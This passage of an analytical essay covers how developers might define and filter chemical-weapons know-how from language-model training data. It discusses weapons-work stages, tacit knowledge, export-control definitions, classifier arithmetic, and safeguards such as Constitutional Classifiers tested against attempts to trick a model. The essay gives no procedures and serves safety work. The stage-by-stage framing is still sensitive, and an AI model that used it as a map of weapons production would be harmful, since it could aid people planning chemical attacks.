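| Analysis | Analysis/verification |
| Stabilization | none of its own |
| Scale-up | none of its own |
| Dissemination | Deployment mechanisms |
| No corresponding stage | General knowledge; bypassing detection; miscellaneous |

Three of the eight categories do not correspond to a stage. General knowledge, the largest category, covers the basic science of the materials and their properties, so it is mostly facts rather than know-how. The miscellaneous category covers everything else, including how people are likely to respond to an attack. Emergency planners also need to know this, so a developer who deleted the whole category would remove some defensive knowledge.

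Li and colleagues leave out stabilization and scale-up and do not explain why. They may have had in mind a small group in hiding, which may not plan to produce or store much, whereas a state that wants an arsenal has to do both. The two subjects may also fall under other categories. The synthesis category covers all preparation procedures, which could include production in quantity, and the miscellaneous category could include almost anything. But someone who reads only the list of categories, or only a score for each, cannot tell whether a model contains any knowledge of either stage. Had the categories been used to label training documents, a labeller would have had no specific category for the half of the plant manual that deals with storage.

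The published questions also deliberately leave out the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and for chemistry and biology they had two more experts check each question. They note that topics such as procurement and synthesis contain questions of very different hazard levels, so they collected questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive as a proxy for the more hazardous ones. This was a responsible way to publish a benchmark, but it makes the categories better evidence of which subjects worried the experts than of how much dangerous text exists on each. Li and colleagues also used the chemistry questions only for measurement and did not try to unlearn the subject.

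### How much of it can anyone write down?

All of this assumes that know-how exists as text, but sociologists who study weapons laboratories have argued for decades that much of it does not. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known version of this argument. It argues that designing a nuclear weapon depends on knowledge embodied in people, and that if one generation of designers retired without training the next, the world would have uninvented the bomb in an important though qualified sense.

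Their definitions are useful for deciding what to delete. The version of the study printed in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy without meeting each other. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and that perhaps nobody can. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. Parents teach it by demonstration rather than with a list of instructions.

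The first of MacKenzie and Spinardi's three bodies of evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By the spring of 1943 its physicists had the basic idea of the weapon and most of the relevant nuclear physics, and some thought the rest would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had written in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of this growth came from a decision to do more of the processing on site, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the rest to practical matters that had looked simple in advance.

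The second is a set of interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s these laboratories had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines that simulated explosions, but the designers insisted that the programs left out important physics and that using them took judgement. They considered a prediction fairly good if the actual energy of the explosion was within 25 per cent of it. The interviewees had an interest in being thought irreplaceable, though the shortfalls they described did show up in tests.

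The third concerns countries that tried to copy an existing design. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) recount that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original, and it produced a noticeably different design.

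These cases do not isolate tacit knowledge very well. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, offers a cleaner comparison. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Dennis acknowledges that they had deliberately tried designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos. The evidence as a whole supports the claim that documents were not enough, but it does not show how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

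### Delay, not prevention

Dennis thinks a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably not stop, but it will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. That gives other governments time to notice and respond.

A little arithmetic shows why missing know-how might work this way. Suppose that a project with tarvolene needs seven stages, that each succeeds at the first attempt with a probability of 0.8, and that success at one stage does not affect another. The chance of getting through all seven without a failure is:

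0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

If the people involved lack know-how for one stage and their chance there falls to 0.4, the overall chance drops to about 0.10, or half of what it was. For a developer this is encouraging, since removing knowledge of a single stage affects the whole project. But people who fail can usually try again. At the stage with a probability of 0.4, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is:

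1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.92

On average, they would need 2.5 attempts at this stage instead of 1.25. The invented numbers leave out accidents, arrests and discouragement, which make repeated attempts harder than the formula implies, and learning, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Still, they show how a gap in knowledge that looks like a serious obstacle when only first attempts are counted can look like a delay once repeated attempts are included.

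Written know-how matters to this calculation because good instructions can replace some of the trial and error. Removing it from a model takes away that shortcut, but not any skill an attacker already has. An attacker who lacks the skill cannot get it from the instructions alone, even if the model retains every word of them.

Unwritten know-how can also become written. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition covers both what people cannot put into words and what they merely have not put into words yet, a distinction that matters for a language model. An experienced technician may never have written down how she recognizes that a procedure is going wrong, but if enough people describe such problems on forums or in theses, a model can learn from them. Li and colleagues say that their biology questions test some types of tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Strictly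 speaking, anything a multiple-choice question can test is no longer tacit, because it has already been put into words. They may mean knowledge that used to pass from person to person and now partly exists in text, in which case a removal target can include the part that has been written down.

### Does the argument carry over to chemistry?

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made similar arguments about biological weapons, stressing hands-on skill and how an organisation shares it. The argument is harder to make for chemistry. In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report posted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the appropriate training can make a chemical agent by following the recipe.

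Danzig's condition about training matters because a trained chemist has spent years in laboratories acquiring the kind of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. His remark suggests that this skill comes with an ordinary chemical education, whereas bomb designers could acquire theirs only by designing bombs. It does not show that chemical work needs no tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi anticipated this limit and gave three reasons not to overstate their argument: earlier programmes reveal how hard the task is, people can bring relevant skills from civilian industry or other military work, and there may be a simpler route to a crude weapon. The second reason is especially strong in chemistry. Nuclear engineers are few, but the chemical, pharmaceutical and pesticide industries employ people with practical experience of most of the seven stages. The overlap with industry that makes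 the text hard to separate also makes these skills common. A developer therefore cannot assume that tacit knowledge will be a barrier at the stages whose text a filter has to leave in.

The OPCW's scientific advisers write in their 2026 report on artificial intelligence that the need for extensive tacit knowledge, including experience in troubleshooting, optimization and scale-up, has historically constrained the illicit synthesis of highly toxic chemicals. They list access to precursors, specialized equipment and supply chains as separate barriers. Scale-up is one of the two stages without a category in WMDP-Chem, but given the advisers' view, it would be odd to leave it out of a removal target for that reason alone.

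### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reports a multi-year Center for a New American Security study of the sect's weapons programmes. It covers the attack in Tokyo and the less familiar history of how the sect developed its weapons and used them in earlier attacks. The second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on key insiders to describe the sect's difficulties in trying to produce chemical and biological agents.

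Aum was a wealthy organisation that had recruited science graduates. It gave specialists their own areas of responsibility, with a lead expert for the biological work, and it had the protection that Japanese law gave to religious bodies. Sarin was hardly a secret by then, and a group with these people and resources could find out what the chemical was and how chemists understood it. Aum still had trouble turning that knowledge into production. Knowing a formula is not enough to make a weapon, which is a further reason to define a removal target by know-how.

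Aum's difficulties limited what it achieved but did not prevent an attack, roughly as one would expect from Dennis's account of missing tacit knowledge. The sect killed thirteen people in the Tokyo attack alone, with a nerve agent it had made itself, so people who cite the case as proof that the barrier holds go too far. It is also unclear from the case how much of the sect's trouble came from missing skill and how much from secrecy, haste or poor management. A single organisation in the 1990s is weak evidence about what a different one could do with today's tools.

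### When machines supply the skill

The strength of the tacit-knowledge argument depends on the skill staying in people, and Dennis gives an example of how it can leave them. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine rather than putting it into text, and today a user mainly has to learn how to operate the machine.

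The OPCW's advisers think that something similar may be happening to chemistry more broadly. Software for planning syntheses now does tasks that used to require an experienced chemist's judgement, and the advisers say it can lower technical barriers and save time. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry them out, so the customer never touches the materials. The advisers cite a RAND Corporation paper that identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. The advisers report that people without extensive practical experience may be able to use shared laboratories of this kind. They also report that assessments of chemical engineering and synthetic biology describe automation as potentially "deskilling" complex tasks.

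If they are right, tacit knowledge will offer less protection, and a larger share of what humans must still supply will be things they can write down: what to make, for what purpose and with which instructions.

The advisers are rightly cautious, however, saying only that automation "may" reduce the reliance on expertise. They support this mainly with reviews and policy papers about legitimate research, which do not demonstrate that an untrained person can now do a chemist's work. They describe automated laboratories as still most common in advanced research settings and cite a review that finds the long-term course of self-driving laboratories hard to predict because of cost, intellectual property and safety concerns.

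Moving a skill from a person to a machine also gives someone else a chance to intervene. The owner of a cloud laboratory can check who its customers are, record what they request and refuse jobs. The advisers report that reviews of automated laboratories increasingly emphasize such controls, because monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture when the person designing the experiment handles neither.

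Automation is also unlikely to affect all seven stages equally. Cloud and self-driving laboratories run experiments, so they most directly affect synthesis, purification and analysis at laboratory scale. Production in quantity, long-term storage and dissemination mostly happen outside these laboratories, so the older argument about experience probably remains stronger for those stages. A developer who expects robots to replace skilled chemists therefore has more reason to worry about written instructions for the laboratory stages than for the others, and will have to revisit that judgement as the machines change.

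## How export controls and research rules describe know-how

Governments have regulated technical knowledge for decades, so a developer who needs a written definition of weapons know-how can start from existing rules. Export rules that covered only goods would not stop a buyer who cannot import a piece of equipment from getting the drawings or hiring an engineer who has built one. Funders of biological research faced a different problem, because a dangerous experiment can begin with a microbe that many laboratories already hold.

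For chemistry, the main text is the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment and Related Technology* (2026), the companion to its list of precursors. Most of it describes plant hardware, but one short part covers technology "directly associated with" chemical warfare agents, the Group's precursors or the hardware. That part applies only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so exporters have to obey national law rather than the list itself. In the United States, the relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers.

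### The vocabulary

The two texts define nearly the same terms. The American column follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, as it stood in August 2026.

| Term | Australia Group | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "specific information necessary" for the development, production or use of a product | information necessary for development, production or use, or for any single activity that makes up use |
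| Development | all phases before production, such as design, prototypes and pilot production schemes | all stages before serial production, with much the same examples |
| Production | all production phases, such as production engineering, manufacture, inspection, testing and quality assurance | nearly the same |
| Use | operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *or* refurbishing | the same six activities, joined by *and* |
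| Technical data | blueprints, formulae, tables, specifications, manuals and the like, written or recorded | no separate entry; a note to "technology" lists similar forms |
| Technical assistance | instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting, including oral help | no separate entry |

"Skills" and "working knowledge", in the last row, are close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge, so the Australia Group's rules cover teaching in person as well as written instructions. A filter can only deal with the written instructions. American law once used the same two terms, and the University of Washington's *Technology* page reproduces that wording. Under the present American note, technology may take any form, tangible or not, including conversation and what a visitor learns by looking. Looking counts only if it reveals technology, and the bureau explained in the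 preamble to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that a person who merely sees a machine has not necessarily learned how to make it.

The choice between "or" and "and" in the definition of use changes which information the definition covers. Under the bureau's long-standing policy, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities, unless a particular control names fewer. A manual that teaches operation and repair but not overhaul would therefore fall outside the American definition but within the Australia Group's. Two people labelling examples for a classifier, one working from each text, would disagree about how to label that manual.

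The EAR also distinguish drawings from the skill of working out a process. "Build-to-print technology" is information from which a capable manufacturer can produce an item without learning the design methods or the "detailed process or manufacturing know-how" behind it. This distinction matters when deciding what to remove from a model, because a drawing may be enough for an experienced firm but nearly useless to a beginner, who needs the explanation it leaves out.

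Some of these definitions fit the seven stages of weapons work quite well, although nobody wrote them with those stages in mind. Synthesis and purification belong to production. Inspection, testing and quality assurance overlap with analysis. Scale-up appears twice, as pilot production schemes under development and as production engineering under production, although WMDP-Chem has no category for it. The definitions don't name stabilization, which would have to count as part of development or production. Procurement and dissemination don't fit at all, because "use" here means running and maintaining a product, a definition better suited to machines than to toxic chemicals.

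### How a control on technology depends on a listed item

The definition of technology is broad enough to cover how to make a bicycle, so export controls narrow it by referring to a list. In the American system, the Commerce Control List has an entry for each group of goods, and separate entries for technology refer back to those goods. The general rule, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page quotes, controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items.

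A table in the *Export Administration Regulations* describes entry 1E355 as covering technology for producing chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States created the entry when it wrote the Convention's trade rules into its own regulations (Federal Register, 1999). It therefore defined the chemistry know-how it wanted to control by reference to the Schedules.

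When the United States added 24 precursors to its list, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that existing cross-references also brought related technology under control, provided it met the terms of the relevant entries. This saved regulators from having to write a separate description of the know-how for each precursor. But technology for handling an unlisted chemical falls outside these entries until someone lists the chemical, however similar it is to technology they already cover.

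"Required" narrows the rule further. It refers only to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for whatever makes the item controlled. The EAR illustrate this with a product that is on the list if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz at most, and adding D and E gets it to 400 or beyond. Only D and E are required:

{A, B, C, D, E} − {A, B, C} = {D, E}

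In the example the manufacturer uses all five, but A, B and C don't count because they don't take the product past the control threshold. The bureau applied the same reasoning in 2016 to a civil aircraft switch that a company modifies for use in a military aircraft. Technology common to both switches stays under the civil entry, and the military entry covers only what is additional or different.

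Many listed items have no performance level like 400 MHz. For these, the regulations use the ordinary meaning of the item's characteristics. For example, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts as "required", however minor it is.

Suppose tarvolene, the invented dye chemical, is on the control list. A dye factory makes harmless products with methods A, B and C, and can make tarvolene only by adding D and E. A removal target modelled on "required" would select only text that teaches D or E. Industrial chemistry would stay in the training data, but so would the plant manual on purifying and storing similar liquids, since it teaches methods that many harmless products share. Keeping the manual is acceptable if D and E are the hard part, but if the difficulty lies in doing A, B and C well, the target removes the wrong text.

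Lawyers have also found "peculiarly responsible" hard to define. In 2015 the bureau proposed a definition that covered anything used in developing, producing or using a regulated item, unless it met one of several exceptions. Twelve commenters objected that the definition was confusing and greatly expanded the controls. The bureau agreed, dropped the proposal and relied instead on a reworded version of the MHz example.

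Under the Australia Group's text, permission to export listed equipment also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it. Under the American notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, this minimum excludes development and production technology, and includes "use" technology only as far as safe and efficient use requires. A developer could apply the same distinction to a retain set, keeping text on how to operate a plant safely even where text on how to develop a production process has to be removed.

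### Published information and basic research

The Australia Group's controls on technology do not apply to information "in the public domain", to basic scientific research, or to the minimum information that a patent application needs. Under these controls, information is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright does not count as a restriction. A copyrighted textbook on sale in bookshops therefore qualifies.

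American law has the same exemption for what it calls "published" technology. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* page as of August 2026, unclassified technology falls outside the EAR once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", with some exceptions, including one that keeps certain encryption software under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* lists subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries and open conferences among its examples. Stony Brook University's guidance for researchers, *Publicly Available Information*, adds unrestricted websites and issued patents.

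Posting information on an open website is enough for it to count as published. When the bureau confirmed this in 2016, one commenter called it a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the posting. Another warned that people might abuse the rule intentionally. The bureau kept it. A third commenter pointed out that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The bureau agreed, but said other laws deal with such cases.

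The research exemptions use different criteria. The Australia Group defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. The American exemption covers "fundamental research", which can have a practical aim. Since 2016, its definition has depended on openness, so the results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), if a researcher, institution or company later decides to keep technology in the results restricted or proprietary, that technology can become subject to the EAR.

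The EAR also exclude what a university teaches in its catalogue courses and the associated teaching laboratories. In 2015 the bureau proposed describing this material as "general" principles "commonly taught in schools". Twenty-seven commenters pointed out that advanced or novel courses might then come under control, and the bureau went back to the old wording.

Export law is a poor guide to what a developer should delete, because language models learn mostly from published text, which the controls don't cover. If all seven tarvolene documents from the earlier example were on open websites, a filter that deleted only what export law controls would delete none of them. Its recall would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because there would be no deletions to divide by. The same laboratory manual could have needed an export licence if its owner had kept it in a company safe.

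The exemption for public information makes sense for export control. Blocking the export of a book achieves nothing if the customer can buy it at home, and a state that tried would obstruct a great deal of science. The same reasoning has some force against removing a single famous fact from a language model. It is weaker for know-how scattered over many documents whose relevance a reader would have to recognize, because a model may save its user the searching and sorting. How much it saves depends on the model and the user, not on whether the information is legally exempt.

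Export controls can also apply to training data that is not public. A developer who trains on a chemical company's internal manuals may be handling controlled technology, and would need legal advice before passing it to anyone abroad. In 2016, while discussing descriptions of systems, the bureau said that a fairly reliable test of whether the EAR apply to a piece of technology is whether its holder would readily share it with competitors. If companies do keep controlled technology from competitors, some of the most useful production know-how never reaches the open web, and a model trained only on public text will have less of it than the volume of chemical writing suggests.

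### Pairing agents with experiments

Research policy could not rely on the same exemptions, because scientists intended to publish the work that worried people. In March 2012, during a dispute over experiments that had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, the US government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern" in the life sciences. "Dual use" means that the same results could be used for both good and harm.

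The policy used two lists together. One named 15 microbes and toxins. The other named seven kinds of experiment and described them by their effects, such as making an agent more harmful, making it resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, or recreating one that had died out. A federally funded project was research of concern only if it passed three tests:

research of concern = listed agent AND listed effect AND direct potential for serious misuse

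The first two tests were a quick screen, since 15 agents and seven effects make only 105 combinations. The last test required a judgement about the particular project.

Either list alone would have covered too much research. The list of agents would have included vaccine trials, diagnostic tests and studies of how patients recover, and the list of effects would have included harmless work, because biologists alter the stability or host range of organisms for many reasons. Requiring both let reviewers ignore most of this work. It also made the rule depend on what researchers did with a microbe as well as which microbe they used.

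Suppose a filter applies the same idea to the tarvolene collection, deleting a document only if it both names tarvolene and teaches a stage of weapons work, and suppose the labellers make no mistakes. The filter deletes the laboratory manual and the process manual, and it keeps the treaty annex, the encyclopedia article and the medical chapter. It misses the plant manual because that manual names no listed chemical. Precision rises from 1/4 under the original name count to 1, and recall rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

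The 2012 policy had this weakness too. Its list of 15 agents included no coronavirus, although one had caused the SARS epidemic of 2003. A separate framework, adopted in 2017, partly filled this gap by covering some research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but institutions had to follow different rules for overlapping work. The 2012 policy was also tied to federal funding, and it covered planned experiments but not techniques that a reader could learn from work on an unlisted organism.

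In 2023 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended dropping the short list and reviewing work on any human, animal or plant agent that could be expected to produce one of the effects. A list of microbes that are already dangerous will miss an obscure one that an experiment could make dangerous. The revised policy of May 2024 partly followed this recommendation. Its first category still paired listed agents with listed effects, but used a much longer list of agents and nine effects. Its second category covered work on pathogens with pandemic potential, including projects that could reasonably be expected to create one, so a project's expected result could bring it under review even if the starting organism was not on the longer list. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous agents.

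That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, by early September 2025. The order's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" contains seven outcomes much like those of 2012 but no list of agents. It covers work on any infectious agent or toxin, provided the work could have significant consequences for society. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to the rules in force in late 2026. A developer who borrows its categories should treat them as ones the government once found workable, and check the current policy before presenting them as law.

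These policies cover microbes and toxins, so they leave out most of the chemicals on the Schedules. A developer could adopt their method more easily than their content. Filtering by the list of activities alone, without the list of substances, could in principle cover the plant manual, but the developer would then have to distinguish it from thousands of ordinary manuals that teach similar things. Research reviewers have more to go on than labellers do, because a grant proposal comes with a named laboratory, a stated aim and someone who can answer questions.

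### The ban on assistance

In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state undertakes never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. This rule does not rely on a list. Article VII requires states to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies through their criminal law.

An engineer who gives a published plant manual to a customer he knows is preparing a poisoning, and explains which chapter to read, has helped with the poisoning, even if tarvolene is unlisted and the manual is in every technical library. A librarian who lends the same manual to a paint maker gives no such help. The two cases differ in what each person did and knew. The treaty also protects exchanges like the librarian's, since Article XI gives states the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technical information for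 permitted purposes.

*Export Controlled Materials*, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's guidance for its staff, warns that any item needs a licence if the sender knows it will probably be used to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that the Export Administration Regulations generally do not control services as such. One exception requires Americans to get a licence for certain contracts, services or employment connected with chemical weapons in various countries. Because the exception concerns the work done, it seems to cover even help that uses only public knowledge.

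A filter cannot apply a rule of this kind, because a document in a training collection has not yet been given to anyone for any purpose. It would also be a stretch to say that a developer assists every future poisoner by leaving a purification manual in the data, since criminal liability for helping normally depends on whether the helper knew what he was helping with. The rule is much easier to apply when someone is asking a model questions. A user who has announced a plan to poison people should get no help with purification, even if the technique is ordinary and many textbooks describe it.

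## Turning a list into a definition of the text to remove

Export law and research policy provide terms for describing know-how, but neither contains a rule that a developer could apply to a page of training text, so the developer has to write one. A control list is a sensible starting point, but turning it into a rule takes several decisions. Published specifications show how developers have made some of them.

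### From substances to labelled examples

The developer first replaces the listed names with a class of substances. For tarvolene, the class might be poisonous liquids that behave like tarvolene in production and storage. The definition can then cover text about an unlisted relative of tarvolene, or about such liquids in general. The developer has to judge how wide to make the class, because one that includes every poisonous industrial liquid would cover much of the chemical industry.

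Pairing each class with each of the seven stages, from procurement to dissemination, produces a grid with seven cells for each class. Each cell describes a subject, such as purifying liquids of tarvolene's type, so a labeller can check a text against one cell at a time instead of deciding whether the text is dangerous in general.

A text can be about one of these subjects without teaching anyone to do anything. The developer therefore also needs a level of detail at which text becomes instruction. For the storage of tarvolene-type liquids, a simple scale might look like this:

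| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | A mention that such liquids spoil |
| 1 | A general explanation of why they spoil |
| 2 | An account of what plants do about it, too brief to repeat |
| 3 | Instructions that a trained reader could follow |

If the developer removes only level 3, trade journalism and most textbooks stay in the training data. Removing level 2 as well would take out many of them. The specification also has to state who the reader is, because instructions that are complete for a process engineer may be useless to a beginner. A model trained on ten level 2 texts may be able to write a level 3 text, which is a reason to remove level 2 too, despite the loss of textbooks and journalism.

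For each cell, the developer then describes what to keep.

| Stage | Text to remove, for chemicals of the class | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | How to obtain them without the usual checks | Supplier catalogues, guides to export licences |
| Synthesis | Working instructions for making them | Textbook chapters on general types of reaction |
| Purification | Working instructions for purifying them | Manuals on purifying a medicine |
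| Analysis | How to confirm that a batch would serve as a weapon | Inspectors' guides to identifying traces |
| Stabilization | Working instructions for storing them | Shelf-life studies of medicines and food |
| Scale-up | How to move their production to a factory | Chemical engineering courses |
| Dissemination | How to spread them so as to harm people | Manuals for crop sprayers and inhalers |

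The plant manual fits both columns of the purification row, because paint makers rely on it and it gives working instructions for liquids in the class. The specification has to settle such cases explicitly, or labellers will classify them inconsistently.

Next, people label a few thousand real documents, and the developer checks whether they agree. The raw rate of agreement is misleading when most documents are harmless. If two labellers each mark 10% of documents as know-how at random, they will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

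kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Labellers who agree on 90% of documents then have a kappa of 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, which is mediocre. A low value usually means that the written rules are unclear, and discovering this before training a classifier saves a lot of work. Once the labels are consistent, the developer trains the classifier on them and chooses a score above which to delete documents.

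### Three rules on one collection

The grid allows for more than one removal target. Let N(d) mean that document d names a listed substance, and S(d) that it teaches a stage of weapons work at or above the chosen level of detail. Three possible rules are:

name rule: remove d if N(d)

name-and-stage rule: remove d if N(d) AND S(d)

stage rule: remove d if S(d)

The name rule defines the text to remove by substance, and the stage rule defines it by know-how. The name-and-stage rule is the compromise between them, borrowed from the 2012 research policy.

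Suppose an invented collection has 10,000 documents:

| | Names a listed substance | Names none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons know-how | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 900 | 9,000 | 9,900 |

A program can check N(d) by searching for names, and in this example it makes no mistakes. It can only estimate S(d), using a classifier that flags 90% of the know-how documents (its sensitivity) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Under the name-and-stage rule, the classifier examines only the 960 documents that name a listed substance, and flags 0.9 × 60 = 54 correctly and 0.05 × 900 = 45 by mistake. Under the stage rule, it examines all 10,000 documents, and flags 0.9 × 100 = 90 correctly and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 by mistake.

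| Rule | Know-how deleted | Harmless deleted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 60 | 900 | 60/960 = 6.3% | 60% | 0.11 |
| Name-and-stage | 54 | 45 | 54/99 = 54.5% | 54% | 0.54 |
| Stage | 90 | 495 | 90/585 = 15.4% | 90% | 0.26 |

Adding the classifier to the name search spares 855 harmless documents and loses only six correct deletions, so it is well worth doing. Dropping the name requirement is a harder choice, because it removes 36 more know-how documents but also 450 more harmless ones, or 12.5 harmless documents for each additional know-how document.

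F1 favours the name-and-stage rule, but that rule leaves 46 of the 100 know-how documents in the data. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a developer worried about weapons may not want to. It is clearer to state the trade-off directly. Let w be the number of harmless documents the developer would sacrifice to avoid missing one know-how document:

cost = w × (know-how documents missed) + (harmless documents deleted)

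The loss is 46w + 45 for the name-and-stage rule and 10w + 495 for the stage rule, so the stage rule is better when w is above 12.5. The name rule's loss is 40w + 900, which is higher than the stage rule's at any value of w. For this collection, using the list alone is therefore never the best choice, whatever weight a developer gives to a missed document.

Even a perfect classifier could not raise the name-and-stage rule's recall above 60%, but the stage rule has no such limit. To match the name-and-stage rule's precision of 54.5% at the same sensitivity, the stage rule would need a classifier with a false-positive rate of about 0.76%, which is demanding but not unrealistic.

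The example makes the stage rule look better than it would in practice, for two reasons. First, know-how makes up 1% of the collection. If it made up one document in 10,000, as assumed earlier, the rule's precision would fall to about 0.18%. Second, the example spreads the mistakes evenly over the harmless documents, whereas a real classifier would probably make most of them on texts that resemble know-how. If 400 of the harmless documents are ordinary process manuals and 300 of the 495 mistakes fall on them, the filter removes three quarters of the model's practical chemistry texts while deleting only 5% of the harmless text overall.

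### Rules that developers have written

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed published specification of which text about chemical weapons to block. The paper describes a safeguard, developed at Anthropic, that checks the questions put to a running model and the model's answers, and blocks harmful ones. The safeguard's rules, called a constitution, describe in plain language what to block and what to allow.

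The constitution's main harmful category is a name-and-stage rule: it includes any conversation about a Schedule 1 chemical that covers acquisition, production, formulation, or weaponization and delivery. Another category covers evading controls on Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals. Judging by the descriptions under its headings, the constitution covers six of the seven stages, including stabilization and scale-up, which have no category in WMDP-Chem. The constitution has no heading for analysis, which WMDP-Chem includes. Two groups of specialists with similar concerns thus left different gaps, so a developer who checks a draft against both lists is less likely to leave either gap.

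The harmless side of the constitution is longer and more instructive than the harmful side. Many entries describe household or school chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products. Others use the vocabulary of the harmful categories in harmless contexts, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program. These presumably keep the classifier from treating words like "purification" as signs of a weapon. A third group lists wrongdoing unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because the classifier is supposed to detect chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general. Another entry covers "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", which roughly sets how detailed a text must be to count as harmful.

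Sharma and colleagues found that adding a harmless constitution improved the classifier significantly. In automated tests, a model guarded by classifiers trained on this constitution refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without them, and refusals of ordinary users rose by 0.38 percentage points. This is a good result for guarding conversations, but it doesn't show how the same rules would treat a collection of industrial manuals, since few of the harmless entries describe what a process engineer reads at work. The written rule wouldn't cover the plant manual in any case, because the manual names no Schedule 1 chemical.

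Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* later restates the rules and gives college chemistry homework as an example of what they allow. This is slightly more advanced than the high-school laboratory protocols on the 2025 list. Most of industrial chemistry still falls between college homework and a weapons manual, and anyone defining the text to remove has to decide how to treat it.

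*ChemSafetyBench* (2024), a set of test questions for language models, selects its substances quite differently. It takes more than 1,700 chemicals from sources that include the Convention, European restrictions on chemicals in consumer products and American rules on transporting hazardous goods. It uses them in three tasks: stating a chemical's properties, describing its uses and giving a key step in its synthesis. Only the synthesis task involves know-how, and 26% of the chemicals in that task are safe and uncontrolled, to balance it. A classifier trained on such a set could score well by learning which chemicals appear on lists. To learn to recognize instructions, it would need harmless texts about listed chemicals and instructive texts about unlisted ones, so the counterparts should vary the activity as well as the substance.

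The harmful categories in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available safety classifier, include "Synthesizing or weaponizing chemical agents" and acquiring precursors or circumventing chemical controls. They don't refer to any Schedule, so recall isn't limited by a list of chemicals. But a labeller with only these categories would have to decide which chemicals count as agents and how much detail counts as help, which would make the categories hard to apply consistently.

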